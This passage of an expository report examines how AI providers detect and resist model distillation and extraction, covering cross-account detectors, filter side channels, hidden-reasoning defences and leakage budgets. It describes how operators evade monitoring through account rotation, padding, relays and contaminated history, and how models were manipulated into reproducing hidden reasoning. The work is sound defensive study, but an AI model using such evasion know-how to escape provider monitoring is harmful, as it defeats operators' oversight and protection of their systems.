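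A new account resets the sum, the graph and the store of suspicious queries, and the provider must judge it against typical new customers. An extractor who sends ten queries a day and switches accounts after a week leaves only 70 queries in each. At that rate, the 4,305 attempts that extracted most of a medical document store would take 62 accounts. A well-funded operator could manage that, but it would be a nuisance for anyone else. Wang and colleagues' experiment used 256 questions on the same kind of assistant, which would take only four accounts.

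Changing accounts is much harder inside a company, where each employee usually has one login tied to their job, so a long memory is probably more useful to the drinks maker than to a public provider. But the employee asked only ten questions about Alden in three weeks, or about one every two days. That is too few to stand out from the daily variation in any sum of query counts. AdvGuard would still need 20 more, and a buffer for harmful requests would be unlikely to keep a question about a lease.

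## Can a campaign spread over many accounts be seen?

A provider can sometimes detect a campaign spread over many accounts from the queries alone, especially if the colluding accounts make up a large share of the traffic and keep asking about a topic that interests few honest users. In the most thorough experiment so far, the best detector caught every plain campaign of this kind while flagging about 2% of honest windows. But no detector was usable when colluding accounts made up 2.5% of the population or less, and on a large service their share would usually be far smaller.

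Most other work from 2026 does not look beyond a single account. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, add up what a user has obtained over many conversations under one user ID, but leave activity split between accounts to future work. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching past conversations for questions that serve the same hidden goal, but acknowledges that the search would have gaps when people use several accounts. The detector by Liu and colleagues accepts windows that mix many accounts, but it flags the whole window without identifying the accounts responsible.

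Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, considers the case where linkage has failed because the operator has hidden every payment, network and device clue. The provider has only the text of each query and the account that sent it.

### Fifty accounts among real users

The experiment used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and treated each anonymised network address as an account. Khilar developed the detectors on about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, using the last 24 weeks of that period for testing. Because repeated tuning on the same weeks makes results look better than they are, Khilar then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks that had not been used in development.

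Each window covered one week and usually held between 64 and 364 accounts. To simulate a campaign, Khilar replaced 50 honest accounts with 50 colluding ones that each sent as many queries as a typical user. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, or fewer than five per account per day, so counting each account's queries would not expose the campaign. In plain campaigns, the questions came from public training datasets, mainly of maths problems. In padded campaigns, half of each account's queries were ordinary questions from real users. A detection counted only if the detector flagged the week with the campaign and not the same week without it.

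### Looking for accounts that lean the same way

The detector first gives each account a topic fingerprint, a list of numbers computed from the embeddings of its queries. An account that keeps asking about one subject gets a strong fingerprint. If its queries cover many unrelated subjects, their contributions mostly cancel out.

Next, the detector compares each fingerprint with all traffic from the preceding four weeks. This removes whatever is popular with everyone and leaves a deviation with a size and a direction. The detector then searches for a group of accounts whose deviations point the same way.

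An early version of the detector took both size and direction into account, and padding defeated it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colluding account leans 6 units towards maths. Replacing half its queries with ordinary ones reduces that lean to 3. An honest student who asks only about chemistry homework might lean 9 towards chemistry, so a search that favours large deviations finds the student. But all 50 padded accounts still lean towards maths, while no other account shares the student's lean towards chemistry.

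The improved version, called hollowed selection, ignores size. It scores each pair of accounts a and b by

R(a, b) = (yₐ · y_b) / (|yₐ| × |y_b|)

where yₐ is the deviation of account a, after subtracting the average deviation of all accounts that week. The score is 1 if two accounts lean in the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The detector sets each account's score with itself to zero, so that one eccentric user can't dominate the result. A standard calculation then picks the group whose members agree most.

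The detector decides whether this group is unusual by comparing how tightly the group's queries cluster around a broad subject with how many of them are near-copies of one another. Honest groups often contain near-copies, for example because several employees use the same template. Both measurements come from the same group, so changes in the number of users or in popular subjects largely cancel out.

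### Calibrating on whole past weeks

To set a threshold, the provider needs to know how high honest groups score. A textbook shortcut is to shuffle past queries or accounts and treat the result as honest traffic. Shuffling breaks up the groups that honest users form, so the threshold comes out too low and honest groups repeatedly set off false alarms.

Khilar instead ran the detector on whole past weeks, comparing each with the four weeks before it, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores. The threshold also needs regular updating. When it was set on early weeks and never updated, the detector flagged 12% of later weeks that had only honest traffic, although the target was 1%.

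Under these conditions, the discrepancy test by Liu and colleagues wrongly flagged 11.6% of honest windows from the development weeks, compared with 0.3% in its original experiment. Real weeks vary more than the randomly drawn windows in that experiment, both in how many people write and in what they ask. A provider that tests one window a week could expect about six false alarms a year at a rate of 11.6%, and about one at 2%.

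The discrepancy test caught 60% of plain maths campaigns in those weeks. The early version of Khilar's detector caught 93% and flagged 0.7% of honest windows. With thresholds chosen in hindsight so that both flagged exactly 1% of honest windows, the test caught 58% and the detector 80%. The gap therefore comes partly from better calibration and partly from a better signal.

### Honest users set the limit

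Users can behave similarly without colluding, which is called benign coordination. For example, students with the same deadline send a model the same problems, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. A search for unusually similar accounts therefore always returns some group, even when there is no campaign, so a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive honest group that week.

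Suppose that in 20% of weeks, some honest group behaves exactly as a campaign would. A week with the campaign then looks the same as one of those honest weeks, and any test must flag both equally often. If the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of honest weeks, it can flag at most 5% of the weeks that contain such a group (0.01 ÷ 0.20). It therefore catches at most 5% of these campaigns. In general,

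detection rate ≤ α / π

where α is the share of honest weeks that the provider is willing to flag and π is the share that contain a matching group. A better detector can't get around this limit, because the queries contain no difference for it to find.

In a simulation with 100 accounts, a single tight cluster of honest accounts reduced detection from 100% to zero. Real traffic was less tightly grouped, but the amount of grouping changed over time. Khilar measured it by dividing the strongest agreement among accounts in real weeks by the same figure after shuffling the queries between accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks, barely above chance, and 2.22 in the later weeks. A provider would have to measure grouping in its own traffic to know what its detector might catch.

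A campaign that differs slightly from honest traffic gives itself away eventually. The average number of weeks that the best possible test needs is roughly

weeks = ln(1/α) / D

where D is the evidence that one week of the campaign provides on average. For α = 1%, the top of the fraction is 4.6. If D is 1, detection takes about five weeks. An operator who disguises the campaign well enough to reduce D to 0.1 gets about 46 weeks.

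### The square-root bound

Short of copying honest users exactly, the hardest campaign to detect sends questions that real users also ask, but includes the useful ones slightly more often. Khilar derives how many extra useful queries fit in before an ideal test would be expected to notice:

m ≈ √(2 × p × (1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

Here n is the total number of queries and p is the share of ordinary traffic that would be useful to the operator. In WildChat, 1.48% of queries resembled the maths problems that the operator wanted. Over twelve weeks at 1,640 queries a week, with α at 1%:

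n = 12 × 1,640 = 19,680

useful queries in ordinary traffic = 0.0148 × 19,680 ≈ 291

m ≈ √(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.605) ≈ 51

The campaign's operator would get about 340 useful answers from nearly 20,000 queries, but ordinary traffic of the same size would have contained 291 anyway. Running the campaign for longer doesn't help much, because chance variation in honest traffic grows only with the square root of its volume. A campaign four times as long could hide only twice as many extra queries, about 103.

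This calculation assumes that the provider knows which accounts to watch. A related bound applies when the provider can tell what kind of user each account resembles but not which accounts collude. In a service with 100,000 accounts, including about 250 honest maths users in a given week, roughly 14 colluding accounts could pose as maths users for twelve weeks.

Actual detectors fell far short of the ideal. They almost always missed one simulated campaign in which half of the queries were real users' maths questions, about 820 a week.

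### What the detectors caught

These are the results for the 17 untouched weeks, with thresholds set in advance. The first three columns are for windows of 64 to 252 accounts, and the last is for whole weekly populations of 260 to 469 accounts.

| Traffic | Size and direction | Up to 20 groups, direction only | Hollowed selection | Hollowed selection, whole weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maths campaign | 86% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
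| Padded campaign | 0% | 0% | 57% | 96% |
| Real questions, half of them maths | 0% | 0% | 4% | not published |
| Honest windows flagged | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

When Khilar repeated the small-window test with different random draws, hollowed selection detected between 50% and 57% of padded campaigns. With a different program for computing the embeddings, it detected 89%. The false-positive rates are rough estimates because all the false alarms came from a few of the 17 weeks. In the main test, the actual rate was about twice the 1% target, so a provider should plan for a rate of about 2%.

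Detectors that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of campaigns in the development weeks.

In the development weeks, the early version of the detector caught 93% of maths campaigns and 62% of coding campaigns, but only 1% of those that used a broad mixture of instructions. It caught maths questions written by people slightly more often than generated ones. The detector evidently responds to groups of accounts that concentrate on an uncommon subject, whatever their purpose, so it also flags honest teams that test a model from several accounts.

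A flagged group is a good starting point for reviewers, but banning only its accounts would leave most of the campaign running. When the early version flagged a group, at least 94% of its members were colluding accounts, but the group contained only 12% to 31% of the campaign.

### What the undetected campaigns were worth

An operator who avoids detection may still gain little. To measure this, Khilar trained a small model, SmolLM2-360M, on the answers each campaign would have collected, then tested it on 400 school maths problems. Before training, the model solved only 3.5% of them.

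| Campaign of 3,000 queries | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Plain maths questions | 10.4 |
| Padded with ordinary questions | 7.6 |
| Maths questions rewritten to sound like real users | 4.4 |
| Real users' questions, half of them maths | 2.2 |

The last two campaigns avoided every detector. The better one kept 42% of the plain campaign's gain, the most of any undetected campaign. A lack of suitable questions limited both. Real users had not asked enough useful ones, and a classifier could easily tell most of the rewritten questions from real messages.

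The 42% figure is weak evidence of what a real laboratory would lose by hiding. It comes from one very small student model and one test, and the gain of 4.4 points is only about 18 problems. The answers came from existing datasets instead of a live model. The program that rewrote the questions was also small, and a current frontier model could probably imitate users much better.

Hiding the queries with padding didn't reduce the student's gain when it already had the skill. A different model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from only 100 maths queries and no more from 900. It was apparently learning how to present answers, not how to do maths. A laboratory that wants to bring out abilities its model already has may need so few queries that it can hide them with almost no downside.

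Detection can also come too late to prevent much of the gain. If an alarm came after the first week, a plain campaign would already have 1,640 answers, enough to improve SmolLM2 by 8.8 points. That is more than half of the 15.9 points it gained from 10,000 answers. A stricter rule, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, took about three weeks to trigger with the early version, and by then the gain was 12.7 points.

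### Fifty accounts among ten thousand

In the main tests, colluding accounts made up between 14% and 50% of each window, but fifty accounts would be only 0.05% of a service with 100,000 users. To study smaller shares, Khilar kept the campaign at 50 accounts and added honest ones from other weeks. The thresholds in this table are set in hindsight to give a 1% false alarm rate, so a real provider would do worse.

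| Accounts in all | Colluding share | Size and direction | Up to 20 groups, plain campaign | Up to 20 groups, padded campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 93% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% | 17% |

The early version failed because it picked the wrong accounts. When Khilar gave it the list of colluding accounts, they scored above the threshold at every population size. In a larger population, some honest group agreed more strongly than the colluding accounts did, so the detector chose that group first. Examining up to 20 groups largely solved this for plain campaigns.

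Setting a threshold in advance was still difficult. The best realistic version of the 20-group search flagged 5% of honest windows instead of 1%, and it caught only 3% to 10% of padded campaigns in populations of 5,000 or more. When colluding accounts made up 2.5% or less of the population, no detector had both a reliable threshold and a useful detection rate. The enlarged populations may also have made detection too easy, since users from different weeks share fewer deadlines and trends.

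Even the largest reported campaign might fall below that share. Alibaba's 3,500 accounts would make up 2.5% of a service with 140,000 accounts, and Claude presumably has many more. Dividing the traffic into small windows at random doesn't help, as every detector failed in all 352 tests when each window contained one colluding account. A provider could use other evidence to narrow the population, for example by comparing only new accounts that connect through residential proxies. That would raise the colluding share, though the study did not test it.

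The data also make it uncertain how well the results would carry over to a commercial service. WildChat contains consumer chats, while most large campaigns use an API, where legitimate software also sends repetitive prompts and benign accounts may be more strongly coordinated. A network address is an imperfect stand-in for an account, because several people can share an address. The main tests also left out accounts with fewer than ten queries a week, which a patient operator would use to avoid detection.

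Khilar, an independent researcher, did the study alone, and nobody seems to have replicated it yet. It does come with code and a full record of failures. Of the 184 predictions Khilar wrote down before running the experiments, 74 were wrong.

### Contaminated history and relayed requests

Contaminated reference traffic is as serious a problem here as it was for the discrepancy test. When a campaign grew gradually over the eight weeks before the test, the detection rate fell from 98% to 32% for hollowed selection, from 89% to 0% for the 20-group search, and from 80% to 2% for the early version.

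A long history does little to protect the threshold, which is the 99th percentile of past scores. The campaign's own scores can determine the threshold once they make up more than 1% of the record, and a single contaminated week in a 31-week history already makes up about 3%. In the development weeks, keeping an old, fixed reference alongside the updated one raised the early version's detection of a gradual campaign from 12% to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2%.

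Relays may be impossible to detect this way. An operator with real customers can forward their questions instead of inventing plausible ones, and Moonshot's relay sent only about six requests per account per day. If each relay account behaves just like the users it serves, the limit for matching groups applies, and the queries alone can't distinguish relay accounts from ordinary ones.

Relay accounts might still differ from ordinary ones, because one account may mix several customers' conversations or the operator may forward only the most valuable requests. Khilar did not simulate a relay and considers doing so the most important remaining experiment. Real relays have left other traces, such as the reasoning references that Moonshot reused in new sessions.

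### Combining queries with linkage

Query monitoring worked much better when the provider already knew some of the colluding accounts. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, Khilar started with 15 of a campaign's 50 accounts and added the 50 others that leaned in the most similar direction. The resulting list contained 96% to 100% of the campaign. This test also used thresholds set in hindsight and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

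The list would also include honest users. If all 50 added accounts were new, at least 15 were honest, because only 35 colluding accounts remained to find. The provider should look for payment, network or device evidence before acting against the added accounts.

Investigators can also look for links between accounts after a detector raises an alarm. A detector might flag ten accounts that share an unusual interest in maths, and investigators could then check whether they also share a card supplier or a proxy. They need not ban the accounts immediately. Anthropic can require accounts that show signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, to verify their identity, and it bans those that fail to do so.

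### Throttling at random

A provider can also test a suspicious group of accounts by limiting its access and checking whether traffic moves to other accounts. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic moved to a second. Khilar proposes provoking this reaction deliberately by throttling the flagged accounts (limiting how much they can send) in randomly chosen weeks. The provider then checks whether similar accounts outside the group become busier during those weeks or just after them.

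The provider chooses the schedule by chance, so nothing in ordinary traffic should follow it. With twelve weeks, each either throttled or not, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible schedules. Leaving out the two in which every week is the same gives 4,094. The provider calculates how strongly the other accounts' traffic would have matched each of these schedules:

p = schedules that match at least as well as the real one / 4,094

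A p below 1% means the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The calculation doesn't depend on past traffic, so it still works if a campaign has contaminated that traffic.

In simulations with real WildChat traffic, this test raised one false alarm in 120 runs without a campaign. When the flagged group included about half the colluding accounts, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to the unflagged accounts. Campaigns that didn't move their work avoided detection but lost 40% of their output. If the detector had already flagged all the colluding accounts, the campaign had no other accounts to move its work to, so the test couldn't detect it.

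The main difficulty is that honest teams also move work to other accounts when one stops responding. A simulated team that did this triggered the test in 82% to 98% of runs. At the accuracy measured in larger populations, throttling also affects about 16 to 42 honest accounts in the flagged group for each detection.

A twelve-week test would also outlast many campaigns. Xiaomi's lasted 20 days, and OpenAI stopped the July operation within four weeks. With weekly steps, a provider needs at least seven weeks before p can fall below 1%, because six weeks allow only 62 schedules. Daily steps could shorten the test, but each step would contain less traffic, making the reaction harder to see.

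### Making extra accounts less useful

A provider could reduce what an operator gains from using many accounts, even without identifying those accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) does this through the random numbers that a model uses to choose its words. The provider groups questions by meaning and counts how many each account has asked in each group. The group and the count together determine the random numbers for the answer.

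A user with one account notices nothing, because the count changes with every question and the random numbers change with it. But when two accounts each send their third question about the same subject, both answers are generated with the same random numbers and tend to be similar. An operator who combines the answers from 50 accounts therefore gets less variety to train on.

The method weakened distillation in five tests of maths and coding but didn't stop it. One student model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 43.59% of school maths problems before training, 73.39% after training on normal answers and 62.72% after training on the linked answers. Across the five tests, students trained on the linked answers still made 56% to 81% of the usual gain.

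Diao and colleagues designed the method for campaigns that copy a narrow skill. It becomes weaker as the questions cover more subjects, and an operator who learned how the provider groups questions could evade some of it. Honest researchers who test a model from many accounts would also receive less varied answers, so the provider would need to offer them separate access. The method would probably do little against a relay, because its customers ask about so many different things that their answers would rarely share random numbers.

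## What do content filters stop, and what passes in pieces?

A content filter checks each query or answer immediately, so it works as well against a day-old account as against an established one. Filters are good at protecting an exact text, or a document with a list of permitted readers, but not a fact that someone can work out from other facts. The best results of 2026 fit this pattern. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against a model released in September and 0.2% of the time against its November successor. Anyone can still collect the successor's ordinary answers.

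### Four kinds of filter

The crudest filter blocks a whole request if it contains a forbidden word. A fine-grained filter acts on something more specific, such as one passage of an answer, a type of data, a topic, a document's access rights or the role of the person asking. It can remove a patient's name and leave the medical advice, or show salaries only to the payroll team.

Memorisation filters stop a model from reciting its training text. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, describe one that works while the model is writing. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether the token would complete a sequence from the training data:

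block token wₜ if (wₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, wₜ) ∈ G

Here G is the set of all k-token sequences in the training data. If a new token would complete one of these sequences, the model instead uses the most likely token that wouldn't. To save space, the software stores G in a Bloom filter, a compact table that recognizes every sequence stored in it but sometimes reports one that isn't there. With about 10 bits per stored sequence, roughly 1% of sequences outside G falsely match, and each false match gives the user one slightly less apt word.

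Personal-data filters look for types of information instead of known passages. Simple rules can find anything with a fixed format, such as a card number, while names usually need a trained classifier. The filter then replaces each item with a label. Suppose the drinks maker's assistant is about to write that Maria Holt, the night-shift manager at Alden, has been off sick since March. The filter removes her name, but her job title still identifies her to everyone at Alden. These filters are probably most useful against accidents, like the medical assistant that disclosed a patient's details in reply to a routine question.

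Before each search, a permission filter looks up which documents the employee may open and limits the search to those, so the board paper on Alden never reaches the model. If the software instead searched everything and instructed the model not to reveal restricted material, the protection would fail once a user got the model to ignore that instruction. Permission filters still have gaps, because they restrict access to documents and not to the facts in them, which is how the Alden plan leaked. They also can't correct a wrong permission, so a board paper saved in a shared folder is open to everyone who can read the folder.

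The fourth kind is a classifier that reads the conversation so far as well as the latest message. "And the other plant?" is harmless by itself, but not after a question about which plant will close. The classifier can catch a forbidden task that someone splits over several messages, but only if they are all in the same conversation. The employee who asked about Alden asked ten questions over three weeks, so the classifier may never have processed two of them together.

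### Copies that aren't exact

A memorisation filter must fix the length k of the sequences it blocks. If k is 5, it will block stock phrases that thousands of documents share. If k is 20, a text passes when every run of 20 tokens contains at least one change, so changing every twentieth token is enough and leaves 95% of the text intact. The filter can produce such a copy itself, because it replaces one token and then lets the model continue.

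Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every exact match with the training data, but training data still leaked (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*). Plausible requests with small changes of style got memorised text past the filter, and sometimes the original request did too. They concluded that defining memorisation as exact repetition is too narrow.

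Filters on document stores have the same weakness, since the answers collected in *Silent Leaks* were mostly paraphrases. A filter that compared meanings could catch more of these, but it would also stop the assistant from doing its intended job of summarizing documents for employees who are allowed to read them.

Exact matching is still worth having because long word-for-word passages, like those Ahmed and colleagues recovered from novels, are the one kind of leak a memorisation filter can reliably stop. Either the providers had no such filter for those books or it didn't work.

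### When a refusal gives the secret away

A filter can also leak the information it protects. If the assistant declines to discuss whether Alden will close but says that no closure is planned at Carrow, the employee can infer that Alden will probably close. The memorisation filter in the formula has the same problem, but it allows firmer conclusions. A sequence of k tokens that the filter blocks is almost certainly in the training data, and one that the model produces can't be, because the filter would have blocked it. Anyone who can tell a blocked answer from an ordinary one can therefore test whether a particular sequence is in the training data.

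Debenedetti and colleagues used this to date the training data of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with a filter against reciting its training code. They tested it on several years of changes to a popular open-source project. With the filter on, Copilot could reproduce all the tested code written after October 2021 and much less of the older code. GitHub therefore probably last collected its data that month, which was also the cutoff for other OpenAI models of the time. The filter seemed to block approximate matches too, which caused some errors but didn't hide the date.

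They also measured how much a filter could leak about text that the model had never learned. They gave GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, a filter covering all 20-token sequences in its training data. Then they added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter's list without training the model on them. They recovered about 90% of the keys by observing what the filter blocked, with an average of around 340,000 queries. One account sending 1,000 queries a day would need most of a year for that, and nearly all of its queries would look bizarre, so an anomaly detector could catch this attack much more easily than the filter could prevent it.

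Differentially private training doesn't stop a filter from leaking information about the training data. It adds random noise so that no single document noticeably changes the model, but the filter's list still depends on exactly which documents the developer used. Restricting the list, for example to published books, might help more, because blocking a passage from a published book reveals little. If the list includes passwords, an attacker can use the filter to confirm guesses at them.

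Detectors that pool the queries of many users can leak in the same way. Debenedetti and colleagues studied one that stores a fingerprint of every picture sent to an image classifier and rejects any new picture that is too similar to an old one, whoever sent it. They submitted 1,000 pictures as ordinary users, then tried those and 1,000 others from another account. The rejections showed without error which pictures had already been sent. The existing detectors of model extraction kept each user's history separate, which avoided this leak but also meant they couldn't detect colluding accounts. A provider that compares users can reduce the leak by not refusing queries immediately. Khilar's detector, for example, compares accounts over a week and passes suspicious groups to reviewers, so an outsider would learn much less from any one reply.

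A company assistant can avoid the Carrow problem by giving the same reply to everyone who asks about any closure. Honest staff at Carrow will be disappointed, because they could otherwise have had a reassuring answer.

### Guarding the model's reasoning

Encryption alone doesn't keep a model's reasoning secret. According to OpenAI, the operators of the July campaign manipulated the model into reproducing its reasoning without breaking the encryption. A model must be able to read its earlier reasoning to continue a task, so the provider also has to control what the model writes afterwards.

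Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes the company's October defences. A two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract reasoning, the API ties reasoning to the context that produced it, and users get summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text. Early evidence suggests that the new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company expressing the same reduction as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the figure covers Anthropic's own platform and that the company puts wrongly blocked requests below 0.1%.

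Anthropic can only count extraction it recognises, so the true reduction is smaller if some operators have learned to hide. Large operators would also still extract some data. If each of the 151 million requests in Alibaba's campaign had yielded a hundredth to a tenth as much, the campaign would have collected what 1.5 to 15 million requests yielded before.

OpenAI described its own defences on 20 November. As 日本時事新聞 reports, they apply to each request in several layers:

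- OpenAI trains the model to recognise and refuse requests for its hidden reasoning, using attacks that worked in the past. The model should still explain an answer when someone asks in the normal way.
- One classifier checks the input for extraction attempts, and another checks the output for leaked reasoning. The second also reads whatever the model passes to outside tools, because reasoning could leave that way without appearing in the answer.
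- The API binds reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If anyone edits an earlier message, the API discards all the reasoning that came after it.
- Older models with weaker protection can't read the reasoning of newer ones.

To test these layers, OpenAI had six AI models attack its systems. The attackers saw only what an outside user would see, and they changed tactics according to the replies. The table gives their average success rates:

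| What the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, defences at its September release | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The two columns differ in both the model and the defences, so the test can't show which layer had the largest effect. OpenAI has since begun adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra as well.

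An average success rate of 0.2% could mean that every technique works once in 500 attempts, so an operator has to keep trying and will be conspicuous. It could also mean that one technique in 500 works every time, and an operator who finds it can reuse it until the provider notices. The laboratory that tried over 12,000 techniques on Claude before starting its main campaign was looking for one that worked reliably. Developers therefore have good reason to follow OpenAI's advice to record successful attacks and repeat them whenever the defences change.

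Even so, a fall from 54.0% to 0.2% is much more than filters usually achieve against people who are trying to get around them, probably because hidden reasoning is unusually well defined. The provider has the exact text when it checks the answer, so it can compare the two instead of guessing what the user intends. Very few ordinary tasks require a model to repeat its hidden reasoning in full, so a strict filter disrupts few users. The binding check needs no judgement because it only tests whether a conversation's history matches the original. None of this holds for the Alden questions, where each answer had a legitimate reader and none contained the secret.

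### What ordinary answers still teach

These defences don't stop people from collecting the answers and the summaries. OpenAI's revised usage policies, which took effect the day it described its defences, ban customers from using its models to write training data, set tasks or grade answers for a competing model. But a filter can't enforce this ban by checking a single request, because a teacher and a rival laboratory may both ask for the same worked solution.

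How much protection hidden reasoning gives therefore depends on how much a copier can learn without it. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on coding and defensive security work by a model of the Astra class. One copy learned from the full reasoning and the other from the summaries that users see. Both then had a little reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws, and on a second security test. 日本時事新聞 gives these scores for the largest amount of reasoning the students could use, about 520,000 tokens:

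| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on full reasoning scored higher in all four cases, but the student trained on summaries reached 73% of its score on one test and 80% on the other. Part of every score may come from what the student could already do before training. The result reversed when the students had fewer tokens for reasoning. With about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, while the student trained on full reasoning scored 13.6%.

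Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that training a student on a model's full reasoning gave almost no lasting advantage. They trained small students on maths, using the summaries and answers that anyone can get from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. After reinforcement learning, these students did about as well as students trained on the full reasoning of the Claude and GPT models. They could not make this comparison for Gemini because Google had already closed the route to its full reasoning. In a separate test with open models, the student trained on summaries was behind at first and caught up only during reinforcement learning. Earlier studies had all measured students straight after distillation, which made the defences look stronger than they were.

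The explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the student sometimes produces one. Suppose a student solves a hard problem in 2% of attempts. In 100 attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

so training has something to reinforce. If distillation from a rough source raises the student from 0% to 2%, reinforcement learning can do much of the rest, and a better source adds little.

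OpenAI's figures only partly fit this account. During reinforcement learning, the gap on SEC-bench Pro shrank from 11.8 points to 7.8, but the gap on ExploitBench grew from 6.4 to 9.8. OpenAI gave its student models only a little of this training and used security tasks, which may depend more on details that a summary leaves out. Javaheri and colleagues also processed the summaries before training on them, as a determined copier would, whereas OpenAI's student apparently trained on them unprocessed. The students in the Javaheri study had at most 3 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the result holds for the much larger models a laboratory would train. For now, hiding reasoning seems to make copying slower and more expensive, and in some fields less complete.

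Providers could instead leave the reasoning visible but make it less useful for training. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, slightly distorts the model's word choices to harm any student model trained on them. Javaheri and colleagues tested it at three strengths, which reduced the original model's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions did almost as well as those trained on undistorted text. Only the strongest version did lasting damage, but it also made the original model too poor to sell.

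The distortion can also be visible. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports reasoning that switched language halfway or turned into meaningless fragments while the final answer stayed correct, and proposes a method that keeps the text fluent. Whether any such method works depends on what the copier does next. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) shows that a defence can remove most of the benefit for one kind of attacker and fail completely against another. A success rate therefore means little unless the developer says which attacker it assumed.

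A filter can protect ordinary answers if the provider is willing to block a whole subject. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block cybersecurity queries, and according to Javaheri and colleagues, they reportedly stopped a rival developer from copying its cybersecurity skills. The safeguards only had to detect the subject of the queries, not who was sending them. But they also block honest security researchers, and a provider could hardly block all maths or programming queries. For those subjects, Javaheri and colleagues conclude that providers need to judge batches of related queries, and that doing so in real time is still an unsolved problem.

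### The objection to hidden reasoning

O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that providers who hide a model's reasoning deprive customers of tokens they pay for and need for supervising agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent has departed from its instructions. Without it, a mistaken agent runs for longer, and the customer may discover the mistake only after the agent has deleted something.

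Hiding a model's reasoning also keeps it from researchers. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Google once showed users Gemini's reasoning, and prominent early research on reasoning built on it, but Google quickly hid it, probably for fear of distillation.

Summaries partly answer the objection. They usually show what an agent is trying to do, and they reportedly also keep it from exposing passwords and access keys that appear in its reasoning. A customer can also watch an agent's actions and require the approval system to stop anything destructive. A provider might also give the full reasoning to customers it has vetted, but OpenAI argues that large amounts of it, even from permitted work, would teach a student model skills well beyond that work.

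The harder problem is that the customer can't check the summary. If the drinks maker lets an agent reorder stock and the agent empties the wrong account, the company's audit trail will contain the agent's actions and a summary of its reasoning. Only the provider can check whether the full reasoning contained a warning.

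## Can a provider cap what each user learns instead of looking for odd behaviour?

A leakage budget caps the total protected information that one user may obtain over all queries, however they behave. It could therefore in principle stop a patient extractor whose questions all look ordinary. Such caps work for statistics about many people, but for answers in ordinary language, the caps published so far are either too loose to guarantee much or so tight that they make the answers noticeably worse.

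### Two permitted totals and one salary

Researchers first studied this problem in the 1970s, in databases that report statistics but keep individual records secret. The obvious safeguard was to refuse questions about very small groups. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed why this fails. Their example is an invented college with 12 employees, whose database reports totals only for groups of 2 to 10 people. Dodd is the only woman who is a professor of computer science, so the database refuses to give a total for that description. It does answer these two questions:

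| Group | People | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| All women except professors of computer science | 4 | $75,000 |

The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

The description of the smaller group is a tracker for Dodd, and a questioner would need a different one for each person. But Denning and colleagues also found general trackers, which work for everyone in the database. Any group of moderate size can serve as one, such as the college's seven men. A questioner can combine totals involving that group to calculate any forbidden total from at most six permitted ones, without already knowing anything about the people in the database. Almost every database has a general tracker. Raising the minimum group size would eventually make the database useless for statistics and still not protect the records.

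Adding small random errors to the answers doesn't solve the problem either. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied a database that stores one secret yes-or-no value per person and reports roughly how many people in a chosen group have the value yes. They proved that if the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people, someone who asks enough questions can reconstruct nearly all the secret values. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so counts always within a few people of the truth would protect almost nobody. To protect people's values, the database must give noticeably less accurate answers or answer fewer questions.

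### Refusals that reveal the answer

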